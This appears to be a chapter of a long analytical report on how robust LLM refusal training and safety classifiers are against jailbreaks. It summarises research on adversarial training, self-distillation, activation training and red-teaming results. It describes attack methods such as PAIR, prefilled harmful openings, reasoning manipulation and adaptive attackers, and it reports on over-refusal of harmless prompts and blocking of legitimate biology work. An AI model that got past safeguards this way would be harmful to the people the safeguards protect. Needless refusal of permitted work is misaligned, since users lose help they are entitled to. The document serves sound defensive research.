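Developers can't yet strengthen refusals as reliably as cryptographers can strengthen encryption by lengthening a key, but many researchers think ordinary safety training could do much better. It usually covers a narrow range of attacks and trains the model to refuse only from the start of an answer. It also often teaches the model what is harmful by comparing pairs of answers, which shows which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable. Developers can change all of these practices, and if doing so made jailbreaks much harder to find, it would show that RLHF has failed so far because people have done it badly.

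Tests can make a repair look more effective than it is. A model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak, and a defence that stops earlier attacks may fail against one designed to defeat it. Some repairs also replace preference training with another method, so their success is stronger evidence for safety training in general than for RLHF.

### Changing the RLHF objective

Safe RLHF, from 2024, stays close to the standard recipe. It adds a cost model, $c(x,y)$, which scores how harmful an answer is, and trains the language model to solve

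$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $d$ is the highest average harm score the developer will accept. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of the excess harm from the reward, and keeps adjusting the multiple as training goes on. Pandit and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable. Their successor, Certifiable Safe RLHF, uses a fixed penalty $\lambda$ that applies only when the average is over the limit:

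$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d,\; 0\big)$$

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about this objective. A policy that respects the limit pays no penalty. The policy that does best on the new objective must score at least as well, so its penalty can't be larger than the reward it gains by breaking the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, that gain is at most $R_{\max}$, and setting $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the average within $\epsilon$ of the limit. (The paper also allows negative rewards, for which this argument needs a penalty twice as large.)

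The theorem therefore limits only the average score, not the score of any single answer. If the limit plus $\epsilon$ is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a model could satisfy the theorem while giving a fully harmful answer to one prompt in 20, and an attacker would look for those prompts. The average also covers only the kinds of prompt used in training, the scores come from a cost model that makes mistakes, and real training only approaches the best policy. Pandit's team acknowledges that the method enforces safety on average, and the team chose $\lambda$ by trial and error without using $R_{\max}$.

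A change to the data may matter more than the theorem. The team trained its cost model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without the comparisons between answers that Safe RLHF had combined with such labels. Ten answers give 45 comparisons but only ten labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Safe RLHF's cost model gave a harmless answer about picking a lock in a novel a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the new model gave it 0.05. The harm scores no longer come from preferences, although the helpfulness scores still do.

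On 120 jailbreak prompts left out of training, the new model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, the answers were rated by the new cost model, which the new language model had been trained to score well on. Human judges saw a much smaller difference. Across 1,172 prompts, they preferred the new model for harmlessness 59% of the time against Safe RLHF and 51% to 52% against two other methods, counting each tie as half a win. The test also used a fixed set of jailbreaks that were not adapted to the new model.

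E-RLHF, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a smaller change, adding a reminder about ethics to the harmful prompts given to the reference model. It is still RLHF by any definition. Ordinary DPO had lowered the average attack success rate on HarmBench by only 2.5 percentage points. The reminder lowered it by another five, while the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell by 0.2 points. Adding the reminder to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe. The defence remained weak against PAIR, the attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt, which still succeeded on 48.5% of requests, compared with 52.5% before the change.

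### Learning to turn back

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep," which diagnosed shallow alignment, also tested a repair. The researchers wrote 256 artificial examples of refusals to harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and otherwise it came at the start. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on these examples, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness.

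Supervised fine-tuning that included half-finished harmful answers cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when forty were. The training also helped against an attack it hadn't covered, the automated search for hostile strings, whose success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Although this was not preference training, a developer could also put half-finished harmful answers into RLHF.

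In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, repaired models refused only about 40% of the time when given a harmful opening of 500 tokens. The original training examples stopped at 100 tokens, which may explain part of the failure. Longer examples would help, but Lyu and colleagues found that inserting harmful text partway through a refusal could also derail it. They propose inserting such text during training so that models learn to recover wherever it appears.

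### Generating attacks during training

Howe and colleagues tested adversarial training mostly on classifiers such as spam detectors, but it can also strengthen refusals. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, define its goal, which amounts to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} H_\theta(x,x')\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $A(x)$ is the set of disguised versions an attacker could write, and $H_\theta(x,x')$ is the chance that the model helps with $x$ when given the disguised version $x'$. The inner step finds the disguise that works best against the current model, and the outer step changes the model's parameters, $\theta$, to stop that disguise from working.

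Searching for attacks in text is slow, so several methods avoid it. Continuous adversarial training changes the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, moving them in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Latent adversarial training does the same to activations deeper in the network. Both take much less compute than generating real attacks, but they start from a fixed set of prompts. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that natural rewordings, such as putting a request in the past tense, can therefore still get harmful answers.

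Hu's team found such rewordings with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere, not only at the end. Given a harmful answer, it can generate prompts that might have led to it. The team generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 requests, kept the 16 that worked best for each request, and ran continuous adversarial training on them. This method, called distributional adversarial training, raises the probability of a refusal and lowers the probability of a harmful answer. DPO does something similar with a pair of answers, but distributional adversarial training doesn't use anyone's preferences.

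The team also proved that if the model's loss never exceeds $M$, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1, then the average loss on the two sets differs by at most $2M\varepsilon$. This is a reason to make the generator realistic. But nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for every prompt people might write, and the average loss is again a poor guide to the loss on the worst prompt.

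Eight months later, Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the released model again, along with two older defences and their own method. One of the older defences, circuit breakers, failed completely in the study of 12 published defences. Both teams used 100 requests and counted a request as broken if any of five attacks succeeded on any attempt. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts each model answered in the later test.

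| Llama-3-8B after | Broken, Hu and colleagues | Broken, Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 96% | 52.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 94% | 98% | 79.2% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 36% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial self-distillation | Not tested | 8% | 44.0% |

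Distributional training looked much weaker in the second test, mainly because PAIR's success rate rose from 8% to 38%. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate rose from 0% to 35%, and the share of requests broken by at least one attack rose from 18% to 44%. The second team evidently ran a stronger version of PAIR, since it also succeeded far more often against the original Llama model (70%, versus 30% in the first test).

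### Letting the model correct its own answers

Akhondzadeh and colleagues think the older methods also go wrong in the outer step. Training a model to produce a particular refusal adjusts its probabilities along that refusal, but gives it no direct guidance about what to do halfway through a harmful answer. Their method therefore has the model correct the answers it actually writes:

1. Several attack programs produce disguised requests that work on the current model.
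2. One copy of the model, the student, sees a disguised request and writes an answer.
3. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees the plain request and the student's answer so far. At each token, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
4. For answers that a judge rates harmful, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Then the next round starts with new attacks.

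The teacher knows no more than the student about what is harmful, but it sees the request without the disguise, and the researchers can also tell it that the request is harmful.

Let $w$ be an unfinished answer, and let $q_S(w)$ and $q_T(w)$ be the chances that the student and the teacher go on to refuse. If $K(w)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between everything the student might write next and everything the teacher might write, then

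$$|q_S(w) - q_T(w)| \le \sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

With $K = 0.02$, the two chances differ by at most 10 percentage points, so if the teacher turns back 95% of the time, the student does so at least 85% of the time. With $K = 2$, the bound is 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. The bound is also not useful if the teacher itself would carry on with the harmful answer. The actual training loss only approximates $K$, so the result explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee how the finished model will behave.

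Attacks succeeded on eight of 100 requests for Llama after seven rounds, and on 14 of 100 for Qwen after five. The improvement extended to cases where the answer had already begun harmfully. There, the self-distilled Qwen refused or changed the subject more often than the distributionally trained one at every length tested. After eight tokens of a harmful answer, the distributionally trained model no longer refused directly. It sometimes complied, but more often it stopped or repeated itself meaninglessly. An ordinary test would count those outputs as safe, even though the model had broken down.

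The comparison favours self-distillation because its training included PAIR, the search for hostile strings and the other main attacks used in the test, though on different requests. Distributional training had used only the diffusion model's prompts and changes to the token numbers. The 8% failure rate is therefore good evidence of protection for new requests, but weak evidence of protection against new kinds of attack. At most five of Llama's eight failures needed no disguise, since repeating the plain request enough times got the model to comply with five of the 100 requests.

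Neither method uses a reward model, so neither is RLHF. But self-distillation works only if the teacher already refuses plain requests. RLHF is one way to teach a model to refuse them, and self-distillation then extends this behavior to disguised requests.

### The harmless requests that models refuse

The 250 harmless prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark that measures over-refusal. They resemble harmful requests, for instance by asking how to "kill" a computer process. The original Qwen2.5-14B answered 84.0% of them. After distributional training it answered 50.0%, and after self-distillation 31.2%. The largest increases were in questions that any reader would recognise as innocent:

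| Type of harmless prompt | Original Qwen refused | Refused after distributional training | Refused after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 0% | 76% | 92% |
| Words with two meanings | 8% | 20% | 68% |
| Figurative language | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% |

The self-distilled model seems to react to words associated with harm even when their meaning is clear. In one case, it called a request to stop a Python program inappropriate, then gave the right commands. A standard exam would not reveal this behavior. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 78.2%, compared with 78.9% before training.

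Developers can reduce refusals of harmless requests by also training on ordinary requests and penalising any change in the answers. When the researchers left this out of a one-round experiment on Llama, the model answered none of the harmless prompts. In another experiment, they replaced self-distillation with fine-tuning on refusals. After three rounds, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of XSTest prompts.

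Refusing more often doesn't explain all the gains in robustness, though. Llama answered about the same share of harmless prompts after each of the two newer methods (42% and 44%), yet attacks succeeded on 47 requests after one and eight after the other. On Qwen, the team also applied two rounds of self-distillation after distributional training. Attacks then succeeded on only one request, and the model answered 35.2% of the harmless prompts. Both results were better than with self-distillation alone. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary safety training leaves models less robust than they could be, since a better method can make them much more robust without making them refuse more harmless prompts.

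Circuit breakers seem to avoid the trade-off, but their 79.2% on XSTest is misleading because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the training data included XSTest. XSTest also makes over-refusal look worse than it would be for most users, who rarely write prompts that sound like requests for help with a crime. Over-refusal matters more to novelists, historians and security professionals, who often write such prompts.

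### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI introduced a different approach, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. The model learns to reason through written safety rules before it answers. It first imitates examples of such reasoning, and is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a judge model that has access to the rules scoring its answers. This second stage counts as RLHF only in the broad sense that includes feedback from an AI. In principle, a model that reasons about a rule could apply it to a harmful request disguised in a way it has never seen.

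In January 2025 OpenAI reported that giving its reasoning models more time to think often made attacks less likely to succeed, even without training on those attacks. The exceptions included requests where the rules were ambiguous. More thinking doesn't help much if the attacker can find wording that makes a harmful answer seem allowed.

A later test of one such model was much less encouraging. Shida and colleagues say that OpenAI used deliberative alignment on gpt-oss-20b, its small open-weight model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) found that fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 12% of requests to this model. An attacking model trained specifically against it with reinforcement learning succeeded on 94%, using up to 40 tries per request and revising its prompt after seeing the replies.

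Some of that increase comes from having more tries. The test didn't include a version of gpt-oss-20b without deliberative alignment, so it doesn't show how much the method helped. Larger models may also apply the rules better. Still, reasoning about a policy didn't make this model hard to break.

Reasoning also gives attackers another target. Shah and colleagues cite research in which models correctly identified a request as harmful early in their reasoning, but their later reasoning gradually led them to conclude that it was harmless. Other attacks manipulate the reasoning directly or make it so long that the model becomes less likely to refuse.

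### Training the internal activations

Developers can train a model's activations instead of teaching it what to write. Circuit breakers push the activations that accompany harmful answers in an unrelated direction, so the model can't easily continue. In tests by Hu and colleagues, hostile strings succeeded on only 3% of requests against circuit breakers, but the diffusion model's prompts succeeded on 92%. Latent adversarial training had the same weakness, with rates of 9% and 94%.

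Shah and colleagues tested a newer method, activation consistency training. It uses pairs of prompts, one with a plain harmful request $x$ and the other with a disguised version $x'$. Both end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which close the user's message and open the model's reply. Training makes the activations at those tokens the same for both prompts by minimising

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\| a_\theta(x')_{\ell,t} - a_0(x)_{\ell,t}\big\|^2$$

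where $a_0$ is an activation in the original model, $a_\theta$ is the matching one in the model under training, $\ell$ runs over the layers and $t$ over the shared tokens. If it works, the model begins its reply as though it had seen the plain request, which it already knows how to refuse. The researchers used only about 100 such pairs for each model, plus 100 harmless instructions.

For comparison, they also trained models to respond to the disguised request by copying the whole answer to the plain one, including the reasoning. They then trained a new attacker against every version of every model.

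| Model | Original, fixed attacks | Original, adaptive attacker | Trained to copy answers, adaptive attacker | Trained on activations, adaptive attacker | MMLU points lost, activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12% | 94% | 1% | 1% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 100% | 30% | 0% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63% | 100% | 36% | 14% | 3.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74% | 88% | 57% | 33% | 2.7 |
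| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% | 97% | 15% | 0% | 5.8 |

These are the most impressive results against adaptive attacks of any training method here. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with text that argued for complying, the models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained to copy answers complied. When they also gave Qwen3-8B the first sentence of a harmful answer, it still refused all 82 requests. The decision to refuse seems to form before the reasoning starts, so changing the reasoning does little to reverse it.

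The attacker may not have tried anything very different from what the models had learned to resist, because it learned from examples written by PAIR and the defence trained on rewrites of the same kind. It also had no access to the models' weights, and the researchers warn that an attack with such access might succeed. They measured lost ability with MMLU, which can miss severe over-refusal. The loss of almost eight points on gpt-oss-20b is also large for a commercial model.

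The method replaces preference training, since it uses no reward model and no comparisons. But like self-distillation, it relies on refusals the model learned in earlier training.

### Whether the gains reach new kinds of attack

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a wider range of training attacks gives broader protection. The researchers trained an attacking model to rewrite harmful requests without showing it any known jailbreaks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for whether the target complied and one for whether the answer still served the original purpose, so turning a dangerous request into a harmless one earned no reward. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the rewrites that had worked.

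This training began with reinforcement learning, using scores from an AI judge, so it counts as RLHF in the broad sense. Complying scored 0, and refusals scored between 0.55 and 1 depending on their quality. The algorithm generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model complies every time, every answer scores 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. If it refuses a certain jailbreak once in 1,000 tries and the algorithm samples eight answers at a time, fewer than 1% of the groups will contain a refusal to learn from. RLHF can therefore fail to fix a jailbreak even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

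After the reinforcement learning, the model refused 48% of the successful rewrites, up from none. To make the refusals more consistent, the researchers followed RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on the model's best refusals, refusals that another model wrote where the first had produced none, and ordinary helpful answers.

The team tested the model on five kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on. They scored answers from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for convincing, specific help. The average score fell 43%, from 0.479 to 0.272. To check that variety was the cause, the researchers repeated the training with attacks written by PAIR instead of the new attacker. The model then resisted PAIR well but improved less against most other attacks, and the average drop was 29%. Two more rounds of attack and defence with the original approach brought the drop to 76%.

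The gains varied by attack. On one set of requests, the score for AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts like a genetic algorithm, fell from 0.509 to 0.128, while the score for PAIR, which changes its prompt after each refusal, fell only from 0.705 to 0.565. The model refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after the training, though its answers became less useful to an attacker. Attacks that translated requests into languages with little training data worked slightly better after the training than before it.

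The model also became worse at ordinary work. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of ten, mostly because it did worse on harder reasoning tasks. It refused none of 100 everyday instructions, but answered only 44.4% of XSTest and 8% of the harmless questions about violence in games and stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this trade-off as reasonable because most public jailbreaks involve some kind of pretending. It might suit a bank's customer service bot, but it would make a tool for writing crime novels unusable.

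When Hu and colleagues increased the number of different attack prompts used in training for each request from one to 16, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, with little change in over-refusal. With 16 prompts that hardly worked on the original model, the rate was 61%. Developers therefore need attacks that are varied and effective, and effective ones become harder to find as a model improves.

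A defence against prompt injection can carry over to new fixed attacks and still often fail against an attacker that learns. Shah and colleagues also used activation training to teach models to ignore instructions hidden in other text. After this training, the fixed injections in three benchmarks, including one that the training hadn't used, succeeded against Qwen3-8B less than 3% of the time on average. An attacker trained against the model, with eight tries per case, succeeded in 59% of cases on Qwen3-8B and 96% on Gemma-4-E4B.

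The experiments suggest that gains carry over well to new requests, partly to new kinds of attack, and least reliably to attackers who adapt. This is enough to reject the strongest version of the second premise, that more care or better data would achieve nothing. It supports RLHF itself less strongly, because the largest gains came from methods that extend a refusal without using preferences. All of these training experiments used open models with about 20 billion parameters or fewer. Leading companies can train against far more varied attacks and for many more rounds, though results for their products usually reflect classifiers as well. In the best adaptive result, no attacks succeeded on two models, but the attacker was limited to 40 tries per request. An expert with weeks to spend would have many more, and could try ideas that no attack program had produced during training.

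## Robustness that comes from classifiers around the model

Some commercial systems have withstood more than a thousand hours of attack by outside testers, but Anthropic and OpenAI also run safety classifiers around their most capable models. A failed attack can be attributed to RLHF only if the trained model refused it, not if a classifier blocked it.

### How a safety classifier works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the design that Anthropic's later classifiers build on. Each classifier is a language model that the team fine-tuned for one task, judging whether a conversation contains forbidden material. The work starts with a list of written rules, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The team turns the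 rules into training data in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model, which has learned to help but not to refuse, writes requests that fall under each rule, and then answers them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. The team adds a large pool of ordinary conversations and trains the classifier to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.

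The classifier learns to predict each example's label. No reward model scores its output, so this isn't RLHF even in the broad sense. The team can also adapt the classifier quickly to a new danger by writing new rules and generating new data.

The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. After each token the model wrote, the second classifier estimated the chance that the finished answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. The classifier had to detect harm early because the user could see everything the model wrote before the cutoff.

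This design avoids some known weaknesses of refusal training. A model that starts by agreeing to a harmful request may go on to complete the answer, but the output classifier makes a new estimate of harm at every token. A classifier also doesn't have to be helpful to the user, so an attacker can't exploit a conflict between helping and refusing. Developers can make it stricter by lowering a threshold, without retraining. But the classifier is still a neural network trained on a limited set of examples, and an attacker can search for inputs that fool it.

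### The first large test

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 of them actively participated. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got all ten answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as a helpful-only model's answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

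None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. One briefly appeared to, but a software error had let text through after the classifier flagged it. When answers had to be as detailed as the helpful-only model's, the most successful participant answered only six questions across all their reports.

Making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker who usually gets a detailed answer at each step can still have little chance of getting them all. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent and an attacker could look up some of the missing answers elsewhere.

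In resisting these attacks, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The team then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, while refusing only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unguarded model. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The study's two most impressive results, no universal jailbreak and few false alarms, come from different systems, because the human red-teamers attacked the prototype and the tests of the practical version were automated.

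### Cheap checks that call costly ones

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported both results for one system. Red-teamers first attacked the older design again, and this time they found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every test question in at least half the usual detail. The red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One weakness was that the output classifier read answers without the questions, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. The team replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer along with the conversation that led to it.

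The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce the cost, the team used a cheap classifier to check everything and called a better one only when the cheap one was suspicious. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and the first sends on a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic, so the average was roughly $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the second on everything. The first classifier can raise false alarms often because each one only triggers a check by the second.

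The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the guarded model's own activations. If $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe calculates a score

$$z_t = w\cdot a_t + b$$

and converts it into a probability of harm. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The model has already computed the activations in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

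Training a probe to judge unfinished text is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations, and a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If training treated all its tokens as harmful, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. The team therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the positions with the highest harm scores. Each change lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it further.

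In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. With $c_1$ close to zero, average compute fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous version's. For the traffic the probe sent on, the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The combination works well because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other.

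The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the usual detail.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (input and output classifiers) | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
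| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions.

The newer design clearly costs less, but its gain in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

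A bug bounty also attracts only some kinds of attacker. No participant who attacked the version with two classifiers in sequence found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Researchers have since shown that automated attacks can also get past classifiers on deployed systems.

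### The price of a false alarm

Even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests when dangerous ones are rare. If ten requests in a million are dangerous, and the classifier catches nine of them but wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, it will block about 500 harmless requests, or roughly 55 for each dangerous one it catches. The prototype from 2025, which refused 44% of traffic, would have blocked about 440,000 of the million requests.

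Developers can accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks, and Anthropic chose to do this with Claude Fable 5. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this extra caution a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifiers should therefore get answers only to requests that are probably harmless.

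For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes much of a penetration tester's work. They should allow benign uses, such as secure coding. The fourth group, "low-risk dual use", includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share of them as part of a safety margin.

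When Fable 5 launched in June, the system normally passed blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, and told the user. Anthropic applied this to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that the January system refused, because a session counts if even one message is blocked, and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.

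Passing flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive for honest users and limits what attackers can gain, but it doesn't remove the need for refusals. Opus 4.8 must still either answer or refuse, so even when the classifier correctly catches a dangerous request, the outcome may depend on another model's training.

An attacker can also learn from the notice to users that the classifier has fired, which could help with the next attempt. Anthropic initially made Fable 5's answers worse for people seeking help with training advanced language models, without telling them. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics said this practice made Anthropic's releases hard to trust. After an intense backlash, Anthropic began openly switching those users to Opus 4.8. The article describes Fable 5's filters as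 still almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

The safeguards were especially restrictive for biology users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. It is often hard to tell such a person from a medical researcher. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says the alternative to a broad block was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

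Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the overblocking became a running joke, and that some users said harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. On August 7 Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier, after spending several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asking experts for comments, and retraining the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so most professional researchers need special access.

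The change shows how much of the original blocking was avoidable once Anthropic had time to define more carefully what to block. It is harder to tell whether the new classifier is as secure. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no new red-teaming results. The 85% fall in false alarms is an improvement if it comes entirely from better accuracy, but if part of it comes from a smaller safety margin, a minor jailbreak is now more likely to succeed.

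### Layers before and after release

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't expect any one safeguard to be enough. Anthropic also protects Fable 5 with refusal training, access controls and monitoring after the fact. It keeps all traffic to the model for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreak slow and costly enough that it can catch the attacker before the technique spreads. Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours before launch, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

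In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI applies the same principle from the start of a model's development. It keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment before staff use them, and then monitors them closely. After public release, further safeguards protect against misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model. When OpenAI discussed GPT-6 Astra's development earlier, it described detecting and containing the model's own misconduct as "a second layer of defense", after a very high standard of alignment.

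OpenAI also gives the trained model some of the credit. It used new robustness training methods for GPT-6 Astra and says the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. This comparison is more relevant to current models than any experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, OpenAI bases it partly on a programme of finding and fixing jailbreaks, and those fixes could have been outside the model. OpenAI also introduced several improvements together. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company listing more reliable refusals, additional protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

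In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November 30 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This pause is separate from the training delay that Lotz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei writes that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how carefully the developer trains it.

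### Which layer earns the credit

A pessimist about RLHF can read all this as a concession that refusal training is weak. Anthropic has been training models to refuse since 2022, and it still won't release its most capable ones without filters that rely on a different method. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier. On this view, developers wouldn't need to pay for classifiers, frustrate biologists or hold back products if refusal training were strong.

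Sharma and colleagues provide some direct support. They measured how often attacks succeeded as they added each layer, using a sample of prompts from the red-teaming programme. They separately tested the practical version of the classifiers against a collection of other jailbreaks, excluding any that failed against a helpful-only model.

| Protection | Success rate, red-teamers' prompts | Success rate, other jailbreaks |
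|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | About 16% | About 100%, by selection |
| Refusal training | About 14% | 86% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | Not reported |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | Under 5% |

The two tests gave similar results. Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked in the first test, and about one in seven in the second. The classifiers then stopped about 95% of the rest.

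This is strong evidence that classifiers provided most of the protection against those attacks, but it understates what refusal training does in general. People develop jailbreaks to beat trained refusals, so a collection of jailbreaks leaves out the plain requests that training already stops. The first set of prompts is also biased because the red-teamers wrote them for a system with classifiers. Some reworded questions until they looked innocent, which often changed their meaning. That probably explains why even the model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. The guarded model also dates from 2024, and developers have improved refusal training since.

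The other reading is that security always comes in layers. A bank with a vault still locks its front door, and nobody concludes from the vault that locks are useless. On this view, refusal training should be judged by what it adds to the whole system. An attack has to get past the classifiers and also persuade the model, so the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{passes classifiers})\times P(\text{model complies}\mid\text{passes classifiers})$$

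The second factor covers only the attacks that the classifiers miss. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacks, refusals alone would stop 900 and classifiers alone would stop 950, so the classifiers miss 50. If the two fail independently, the model refuses 45 of those 50 and five get through. But the model could also refuse all 50, or comply with all 50, in which case the refusals have added nothing.

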